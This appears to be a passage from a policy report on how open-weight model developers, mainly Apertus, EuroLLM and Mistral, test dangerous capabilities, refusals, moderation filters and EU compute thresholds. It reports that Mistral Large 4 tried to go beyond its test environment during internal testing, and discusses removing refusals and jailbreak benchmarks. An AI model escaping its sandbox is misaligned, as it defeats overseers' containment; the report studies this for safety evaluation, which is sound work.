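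The companies also report little about dangerous capabilities in languages other than English. OpenAI tested general knowledge in 14 languages, and the larger gpt-oss model scored between 83% and 86% in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. But it doesn't break down its biology, cyberattack or refusal results by language. Google doesn't break down the verdicts in its Gemma reports by language either.

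The industry has begun to treat English-only testing as a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) argues that such tests may underestimate what a model can produce, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

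Suppose the best description of an old industrial process is in a Czech manual, and a model learned the process from it. The model might explain the process when asked in Czech but give only a vague answer in English. Testers working in English would conclude that the model lacks this knowledge, though a Czech speaker could easily show otherwise. Translating the English questions into Czech would solve only part of the problem, because nobody would have written a question about the Czech manual.

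A separate risk is that refusals may be weaker in some languages, as they are for Apertus 1.5 in Serbian. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

The Apertus team, with far less money, reported more on this point than OpenAI or Google did for their open-weight models, but it gave no scores by language for weapons knowledge. European public developers deliberately train on text in languages that English-centred companies use less. They therefore have the most reason to write dangerous-capability questions in those languages, and they employ many of the people who could do it.

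## What Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek report for theirs

Among the companies that publish model weights, Mistral is the closest counterpart to the public developers. It is French, trains its models in its own European data centres and offers customers independence from American providers. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the training data for its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, spans more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. The model has about a trillion parameters, far more than any model the public developers have built, though it uses only around 50 billion of them for each token.

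Mistral first offered a preview through its online service. It published the weights three weeks later, on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

### A refusal rate of 96.6%

According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average, the highest rate of any open-weight model. The average covers three tests. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests that testers can combine with jailbreaks. AgentHarm gives the model tools and a task with several steps. A mild, invented example is finding a rival restaurant's booking page and reserving every table under false names.

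An average of three tests can hide a weak result. Large 4 could reach the same average by refusing every request on two of them and only 89.8% on the third. That would matter most if the third were AgentHarm, because Mistral promotes the model for autonomous work.

Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* rounds the figure to 97% and cites it as reassurance about cyberattacks. But the three tests cover many kinds of harm, so 97% is not the refusal rate for hacking requests. ITPro quotes Mistral's claim that the model has a "propensity to refuse malicious requests regarding cybersecurity", but gives no number.

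It would also help to know how often Large 4 refuses harmless requests. Some of Apertus 1.5's safety improvement came with many unnecessary refusals. A similar result would be a particular problem for Mistral because its intended customers include security teams, who regularly make harmless requests that a model might refuse.

### Hacking skill as a selling point

Mistral also publicises how good Large 4 is at cybersecurity. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how well models find and fix flaws in real software. In one of its three tests, CyberGym-E2E-AA, the model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives these scores, in percent except for the index:

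| Model | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 51 | 16 | 82 | 50 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 63 | 26 | 79 | 56 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 56 | 20 | 74 | 50 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 27 | 1 | 29 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 63 | 37 | 0 | 33 |

The two closed models declined some of the tasks, which explains their scores of 0% and 1%. The index appears to be the plain average of the three tests, since for Large 4

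$$\frac{51 + 16 + 82}{3} \approx 50$$

and for GPT-6 Astra the same sum gives 33. The index therefore depends on willingness as well as skill. On the first two tests alone, GPT-6 Astra averages 50% and Large 4 about 34%. Mistral's claim to have one of the five best models in the world for cybersecurity rests partly on the refusals of its competitors.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 solved 37 of the 40 tasks (93%) in Cybench, which come from security competitions. It argues that refusals get in the way of defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. This is a fair point, since a hospital's security officer may need a working demonstration that outsiders can break into the appointment system. However, someone trying to steal patient records needs the same demonstration and can give the model the same reason. Mistral's refusal rate and hacking scores come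 from different prompts, so they don't show how the model separates defenders from attackers.

These scores are still better evidence of dangerous capabilities than the refusal rate, because they measure what the model can do. OpenAI used similar challenges to judge whether gpt-oss was safe to release, and compared the results with a level of capability it had defined as dangerous. Mistral, by contrast, presents its scores as a benefit to customers. The scores cover only hacking, not chemical or biological weapons.

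Mistral could argue, as OpenAI did, that its release adds little to what people can already download. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was already available and has a higher index score than the preview or the final version of Large 4, which scored 51. The argument is weaker for CyberGym, where Large 4 had the highest score of the models Artificial Analysis tested.

### Three weeks of outside testing

Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state institutions a version of Large 4 with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities for red teaming, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. ITPro reports that Mistral would release the weights only after the security tests.

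This procedure is sensible and resembles the Apertus team's decision to give Swiss security specialists copies of Apertus 1.5 with the refusals removed. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told reporters that "it's impossible to contain access" once a model is out. Tests can therefore change the outcome only if developers run them before release.

The public learned little about what the testers found. CNA reports that testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance, but gives no safety results. The Apertus team did publish Orange Cyberdefense's conclusion that its model was of limited use to an attacker.

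In the meantime, Mistral also gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, and says this improved its coding and defensive security work. If the testers spent those weeks on the preview, their findings apply to a less capable model than the one Mistral released. Mistral could resolve this by stating which version the testers used last.

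Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment during Mistral's own testing, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. He said Mistral had expected this and prevented it. A company that plans to run Large 4 on its own servers can't judge how strong its barriers need to be without knowing how often this happened or what the model tried to reach.

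Mistral has made a general commitment to assess its models for child sexual abuse material, for example through red teaming or phased deployment. A deployer would learn more from a result, such as the Apertus team's finding that copies of its model without refusals were no more useful for producing this material than other models of the same size.

Outsiders also have less information about these models than about the public ones. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero for information about its web crawling, because the company had described only the program that fetches pages for users of its chatbot. By contrast, anyone can search much of EuroLLM's instruction data for refusals.

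### Filters that do not come with the weights

Mistral warns that the safeguards on its online service don't automatically apply to copies of its models that people run themselves. Whoever runs a copy has to add their own. In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight program for this purpose.

Shieldstral turns moderation into a yes-or-no question. The deployer supplies some context and, if necessary, a definition of unsafe content, then a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" and the text or image to judge. The program doesn't write an answer. It compares the raw scores *z* that it gives to the words "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

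$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0.5, the result is about 0.82. A school might block everything above 0.3, while a newspaper that publishes war reporting might set the limit at 0.9.

This flexibility would suit the public developers, who leave much of the filtering to deployers. But a filter checks only for the content it is set to detect, so one set to detect text that promotes physical violence could let through a calm explanation of how to disable a burglar alarm. Deployers would also have to test Shieldstral in their own language, because Llama Guard had trouble with Catalan and OpenAI's moderation tool had trouble with Portuguese.

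MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, previously tested an older Mistral model in French and rated it "Very Good" for safety. The entry was called *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, so the rating applies to the model and a filter together. Someone who downloaded only the weights would have had a less protected system.

The grade is more lenient than it sounds. In the category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, MLCommons awards "Very Good", its second-highest grade, to any system that gives unsafe answers to between 0.1% and 15.1% of the prompts. For hate, the upper limit is 4.9%.

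### What the EU code of practice would add

The EU's AI Act may require more from Mistral than from OpenEuroLLM, whose Prelude model stayed far below the computing threshold for systemic risk. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a rough assumption, the time needed to reach the threshold would be

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}800 \times 10^{15}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

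or about 30 days. A training run for a model of this size could easily take longer.

The EU has a code of practice for developers in this position. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the law, with a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. A talk published as *The EU Code of Practice* lists the four risks that these developers must always address: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers are expected to write a safety framework, which sets out their general rules, and a report on each model.

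A published report of this kind on Large 4 could provide most of the information missing from the launch. It would have to cover weapons as well as hacking, and its section on loss of control could explain how the model tried to leave its test environment. The public developers could use the same four headings for their own models, even where the law doesn't require it.

### Qwen and DeepSeek in other developers' tests

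Some of the most useful figures on the Chinese models come from their competitors. In the Apertus team's tests, Alibaba's Qwen models complied with far fewer HarmBench prompts overall than Apertus did.

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Qwen 3 Thinking, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did not differ significantly from a copy of gpt-oss adapted for misuse on written questions testing knowledge about creating a biological threat. That copy outscored human experts, so the three Chinese models probably did too, even though OpenAI had not adapted them.

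These results are for R1, an older model, so they can't show how dangerous DeepSeek's current models, V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, are. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion but scores higher on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Punto Informatico reports that it also beats the final version of Large 4 on a cybersecurity benchmark.

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, and tested the model with and without an added risk-control system. Testing both ways is useful for any open-weight developer, because the results without the system are the ones that apply to a downloaded copy.

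Ubicloud, a cloud company, also tries to test the weights alone in a safety comparison that includes DeepSeek V4. It sends requests through a program that adds no instructions or filters, and measures refusals with StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. However, it reaches some models through commercial services, including the Chinese company Moonshot's own service. Such services could filter requests before they reach the model, so testers can be sure they are measuring the weights alone only if they run them independently.

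Government institutes have also begun to test Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber capabilities of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai. Any institute with enough computing power could do the same for Apertus, EuroLLM or ALIA without asking the developers, since those weights are also public.

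## Whether models of this strength need dangerous-capability tests

Of the five public developers, only the Apertus team has reported tests of dangerous capabilities. The other four could argue that their models are too weak to need such tests, that people can already download better models, that the law doesn't require the tests, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. There is evidence for each of these points.

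### The case against testing

The best evidence of weakness comes from one of the developers. *EuroLLM-22B* gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. All the models answered without a separate reasoning mode:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, % correct |
|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 21.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 24.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 26.8 |
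| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 47.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 58.6 |

Random guessing scores 25% on average, and with so few questions, chance alone can easily produce a score anywhere from 19% to 31%. None of the four public models does measurably better than guessing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a larger GPQA set and let the models write out their steps before answering. Apertus 70B scored 30.6%, slightly better than chance would explain, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 59.6%.

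An attacker would also have trouble trusting these models' answers. When Xu and colleagues asked Apertus 1.5 70B short factual questions, it got 23.3% right, declined 17.1% and answered the rest incorrectly. The 8B model got only 15.2% right. Someone who relied on such a model for a complicated and dangerous procedure would probably waste months on its mistakes.

Stronger models are already publicly available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI judged that even copies it had deliberately adapted for misuse stayed below its danger threshold in biology and cyberattacks. If that judgement was right, a model that does no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond should be further below the threshold. It is also hard to see what EuroLLM-22B would add for an attacker who can already download gpt-oss.

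The law doesn't require these tests either unless a model poses systemic risk, which the EU's AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ for the first Apertus 70B, about two thirds of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has little reason to do so for models with scores like these.

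Finally, expert testing is expensive. OpenAI used scientists with doctorates, unpublished laboratory procedures and outside reviewers. A university team that paid for these would have less money to address failures its users meet every day, such as invented facts or missing health warnings in Serbian. A developer that has not yet measured refusals in the languages it exists to serve therefore has a strong reason to do that first.

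### Hazardous knowledge in a weak model

The argument from weakness assumes that a model that fails graduate science questions also lacks hazardous knowledge. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that the Apertus team used for version 1.5, makes it possible to check. Four models have scores on both tests, from *EuroLLM-22B* and from Xu and colleagues:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP |
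|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 21.4 | 54.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 24.6 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6 | 57.1 |

Apertus 1.0 70B has the lowest GPQA score of the four but comes second on WMDP, only 2.2 points behind Llama. A rough correction for guessing shows how much knowledge that represents. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score *s* on a four-option test is

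$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This formula gives about 40% for Apertus and 43% for Llama on WMDP, but it gives Apertus zero on GPQA Diamond. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the models wrote out their GPQA answers while the Apertus team scored WMDP by the probability a model gave to each option. GPQA also mostly tests reasoning and WMDP mostly tests recall, so a developer can't infer a low WMDP score from a low GPQA score.

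However, WMDP tests only textbook knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and someone who knows the answers may still be unable to carry out an attack. The test also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

If every question counts equally, cybersecurity also makes up more than half of the single WMDP average that the Apertus team reports, because the benchmark has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Apertus 1.5 70B's average of 56.7% would be consistent with hypothetical scores of 45% in cybersecurity, 50% in chemistry and 77% in biology. A biosecurity specialist would interpret 77% in biology quite differently from an overall average of 56.7%. The Apertus team could show how the model performed in each subject by publishing the three scores separately.

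The test costs almost nothing to run. Suppose each question with its options takes 300 tokens and the software reads it four times, once per option. That makes about 4.4 million tokens. Even at the speed at which the Apertus team trained its 70B model in the longest stage, 562 tokens per second on each processor, this would take

$$\frac{3{,}668 \times 4 \times 300}{562} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ processor-seconds}$$

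or a little over two processor-hours. By Xu and colleagues' count, the logged training runs for Apertus 1.5 took about 2 million.

The WMDP test also needs no new software. The Apertus team runs its benchmarks on its own version of EleutherAI's test library, which includes WMDP. The benchmark list for the first Apertus models does not include WMDP, although Li and colleagues had published the test more than a year earlier.

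A low WMDP score would need checking, because scoring by probabilities can give misleading results. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge that the team scored in the same way, Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 50.8% to 27.6% after one stage of training, then rose to 75.5% after the next. The model is very unlikely to have lost that knowledge and then regained it, so the drop probably came from the scoring method. A developer that wants to use WMDP as evidence that a model is weak should also test it with written answers, ideally using a copy trained not to refuse.

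### One premise, two conclusions

The Apertus team and OpenAI both assume that anyone can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. In response, the Apertus team (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025) left deployers to handle jailbreaks and concentrated on the training data, while OpenAI measured what adapted copies of its model could do that same year.

OpenAI's conclusion follows more directly, because a developer can't know whether a model's abilities are low enough without measuring them. The Apertus team largely adopted this position with version 1.5. EuroLLM, ALIA and OpenEuroLLM also publish weights, so the same reasoning applies to them.

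Publishing the weights is also irreversible. Swiss AI advises users to download new weights every six months so that updated filters for personal data take effect, and it collects an email address from everyone who downloads the model. If someone discovered a dangerous ability next year, the team could email them all and ask them to switch to newer weights. A hospital would probably comply, but a person who wanted the dangerous ability would keep the old copy.

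Later versions may be stronger than the first. The GPQA scores are for Apertus 1.0, and version 1.5 can reason at length before it answers, which raised the 8B model's mathematics results by up to 20 points. On a test of calling outside tools, the 70B model improved from 58.0% to 70.1%, close to Llama 3.3 70B's 71.6%. A model that can search the web also depends less on what it remembers. Tool calls don't yet work in the reasoning mode, but that limitation comes from how people run the model at launch and could soon disappear.

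The legal argument weakens with each version too, because the AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment of the model's public summary, lists version 1.5 as a new model, but Swiss AI built it by training version 1.0 further. Xu and colleagues don't give a total for the extra operations, but their performance figures allow an estimate. For each stage *i* of training, it is

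$$C = \sum_i D_i \,\frac{F_i}{R_i}$$

where *D* is the number of tokens, *F* the operations per second on each processor and *R* the tokens per second on each processor. The longest stage of the 70B model's training gives 1.21 × 10¹² × (257 × 10¹² / 562) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³. All seven stages together come to about 1.1 × 10²⁴, not counting the later instruction and preference training. Apertus 1.5 70B is therefore at roughly 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 79% of the threshold.

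Two more updates of the same size would bring the total to about 10.1 × 10²⁴, just over the legal threshold. The Apertus team may then have to carry out evaluations that are now optional, and having several years of comparable results by that point would help. The smaller models in the other families are not approaching the threshold.

### Where the public model may be the stronger one

The argument about better alternatives needs a more exact form. If *E* is the set of models people can already download and *m* the new one, the added risk is

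$$\Delta R = R(E \cup \{m\}) - R(E)$$

where *R* is the harm that people could do with the models in the set. The usual shortcut compares *m* with the best model in *E* and treats the difference as zero if *m* is weaker. This works for biology questions in English, at which the public models are clearly behind. It is least convincing for propaganda in small languages, because writing small languages well is what some of these models are for.

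Xu and colleagues publish automatic translation scores, for which higher is better. The last column gives the better score of Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 12B:

| Translation | Apertus 1.5 8B | EuroLLM-22B | Better Gemma model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Romansh (Rumantsch Grischun) | 65.7 | 34.4 | 49.3 |
| German to Romansh (Sursilvan) | 62.2 | 31.4 | 45.5 |
| English to Estonian | 55.8 | 60.9 | 55.2 |
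| English to Latvian | 54.8 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| English to Lithuanian | 52.0 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| English to Serbian (Cyrillic) | 8.2 | 32.5 | 59.3 |

EuroLLM leads in the three languages of the Baltic states by only about three to six points, so a propagandist who writes in Latvian already has nearly as good a tool in Gemma. The gap between models is much larger in Romansh. Human judges rated translations into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. Apertus 1.5 8B got 77.1, EuroLLM-22B 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B 0.0. The judges did not rate Gemma. They came from among the authors and their professional contacts, but it is hard to attribute a difference between usable and useless text to bias.

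Apertus therefore lets people do something in Romansh that the other open models in this comparison don't do well. Its weakness at science doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can combine models. Someone could have a stronger model write a hundred persuasive posts in German and use Apertus only to translate them into Romansh. The formula covers this case because it compares sets of models, but the shortcut doesn't.

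Closed chatbots may write better Romansh than any of these models, but their providers can see unusual activity and close accounts. Nobody can do that with a copy of Apertus on a private computer, so the fairest comparison is with other models that people can run themselves.

The Apertus team recognised this danger early and tested for it in both versions. For version 1.5, it imagined an attacker who gives the model real posts as examples and asks for false biographies of journalists, social media posts and short articles. Common free detectors still recognised the texts as machine-written in several languages with small or medium amounts of training data. Xu and colleagues don't name these languages in their account of the test. Of the five languages they name as used throughout the manual tests, only Serbian in Cyrillic script has a small amount of training data.

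Serbian was an unlucky choice for version 1.5 because the new 8B model scores 8.2 for translation into it, compared with 54.9 for its predecessor, perhaps because it now answers in the Latin alphabet. A poor result in Serbian would be weak evidence about Romansh, in which the model improved.

Detectors also don't measure how much risk a release adds. A better test would be to show Romansh speakers unlabelled posts by Apertus, the best other open model and people, and ask them which ones a neighbour might have written. The team already has the annotators and the side-by-side method from its translation study. If readers accepted the Apertus posts and rejected the other model's, the release would have added a real capability for deception.

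Such a result would probably not justify withholding the model. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, who benefit from the same fluency that a propagandist would misuse. But the team could warn Romansh newspapers and schools before release, and it could no longer rely on the general claim that better models already exist.

### What a test result can prove

A high score on a knowledge test does not show that a model would help someone build a weapon. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those who had language models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

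This result supports the sceptics. The trial used language models from mid-2025, and public models that score at about chance level on GPQA would presumably have helped even less. The result is also a reason not to treat WMDP as a measure of danger, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work.

But the numbers are very small. If the groups were about equal, the percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference is

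$$-1.4 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{5.2 \times 94.8}{77} + \frac{6.6 \times 93.4}{76}} \approx -1.4 \pm 7.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about six. A gain of six points would nearly double the success rate of the internet-only group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. The trial makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, and it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

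A university consortium should not have to repeat a trial like this for a model of 9 or 22 billion parameters. It can rely on the existing result if it shows that its own model is weaker in the relevant subject. A GPQA score is not enough to show this, given how well Apertus does on WMDP. Reporting the model's WMDP biology score alongside those of models that researchers have studied more closely would make the argument much stronger and take only a few processor-hours.

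Models of this strength therefore need dangerous-capability tests, but mostly cheap ones. A sensible rule would have developers publish WMDP scores for each subject with every release and decide beforehand which score would lead to expert testing. For example, a biology score clearly above that of the best open model of similar size could trigger it. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a lead of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance. The rule would also need a fixed upper limit, to prevent the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

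Public developers should focus their expensive testing on the areas where their models are unusual. For Apertus and EuroLLM, that means languages with few speakers more than virology. If developers can get expert help from other parts of the state, as the Apertus team did, the argument that dangerous-capability tests cost too much becomes weaker, particularly for a national programme such as ALIA.

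### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

A developer might prefer to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI's partial filtering for gpt-oss seemed to achieve little, but more thorough filtering appears to work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

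This is a better defence for open weights than refusals, which an attacker can remove with far less effort. The filtered models were close in size to EuroLLM-9B, Apertus 8B and Prelude, so a public developer could use the method. Its main weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Apertus 1.5 accepts prompts of up to 262,144 tokens, enough for several textbooks, and its better tool use makes it easier to connect to a search engine.

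Filtering the 2 trillion tokens that version 1.5 added to the training of Apertus 70B would not have removed what the model had learned from the first 15 trillion. Starting again from filtered data would mean repeating a training run that used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, whereas the logged runs for both 1.5 models used about 1.1. OpenEuroLLM could still filter the data for its planned larger model before training begins.

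The Apertus team publishes its datasets and the code that prepares them. If it also published a filter for weapons knowledge, anyone could run the filter in reverse to collect the documents it was designed to remove. The team could instead keep the filter private and publish the number of removed documents and the effect on test scores. That would make the model slightly less reproducible, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

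A developer that filtered its training data would still need to test for dangerous capabilities, because filters miss things. It would have to train one small model on the filtered data and another on the full data, then compare their scores on WMDP's biology questions and on ordinary biology exams. If the filter worked, the model trained on filtered data would score closer to 25% on WMDP, which is what guessing would give, and about the same as the other model on the ordinary exams.
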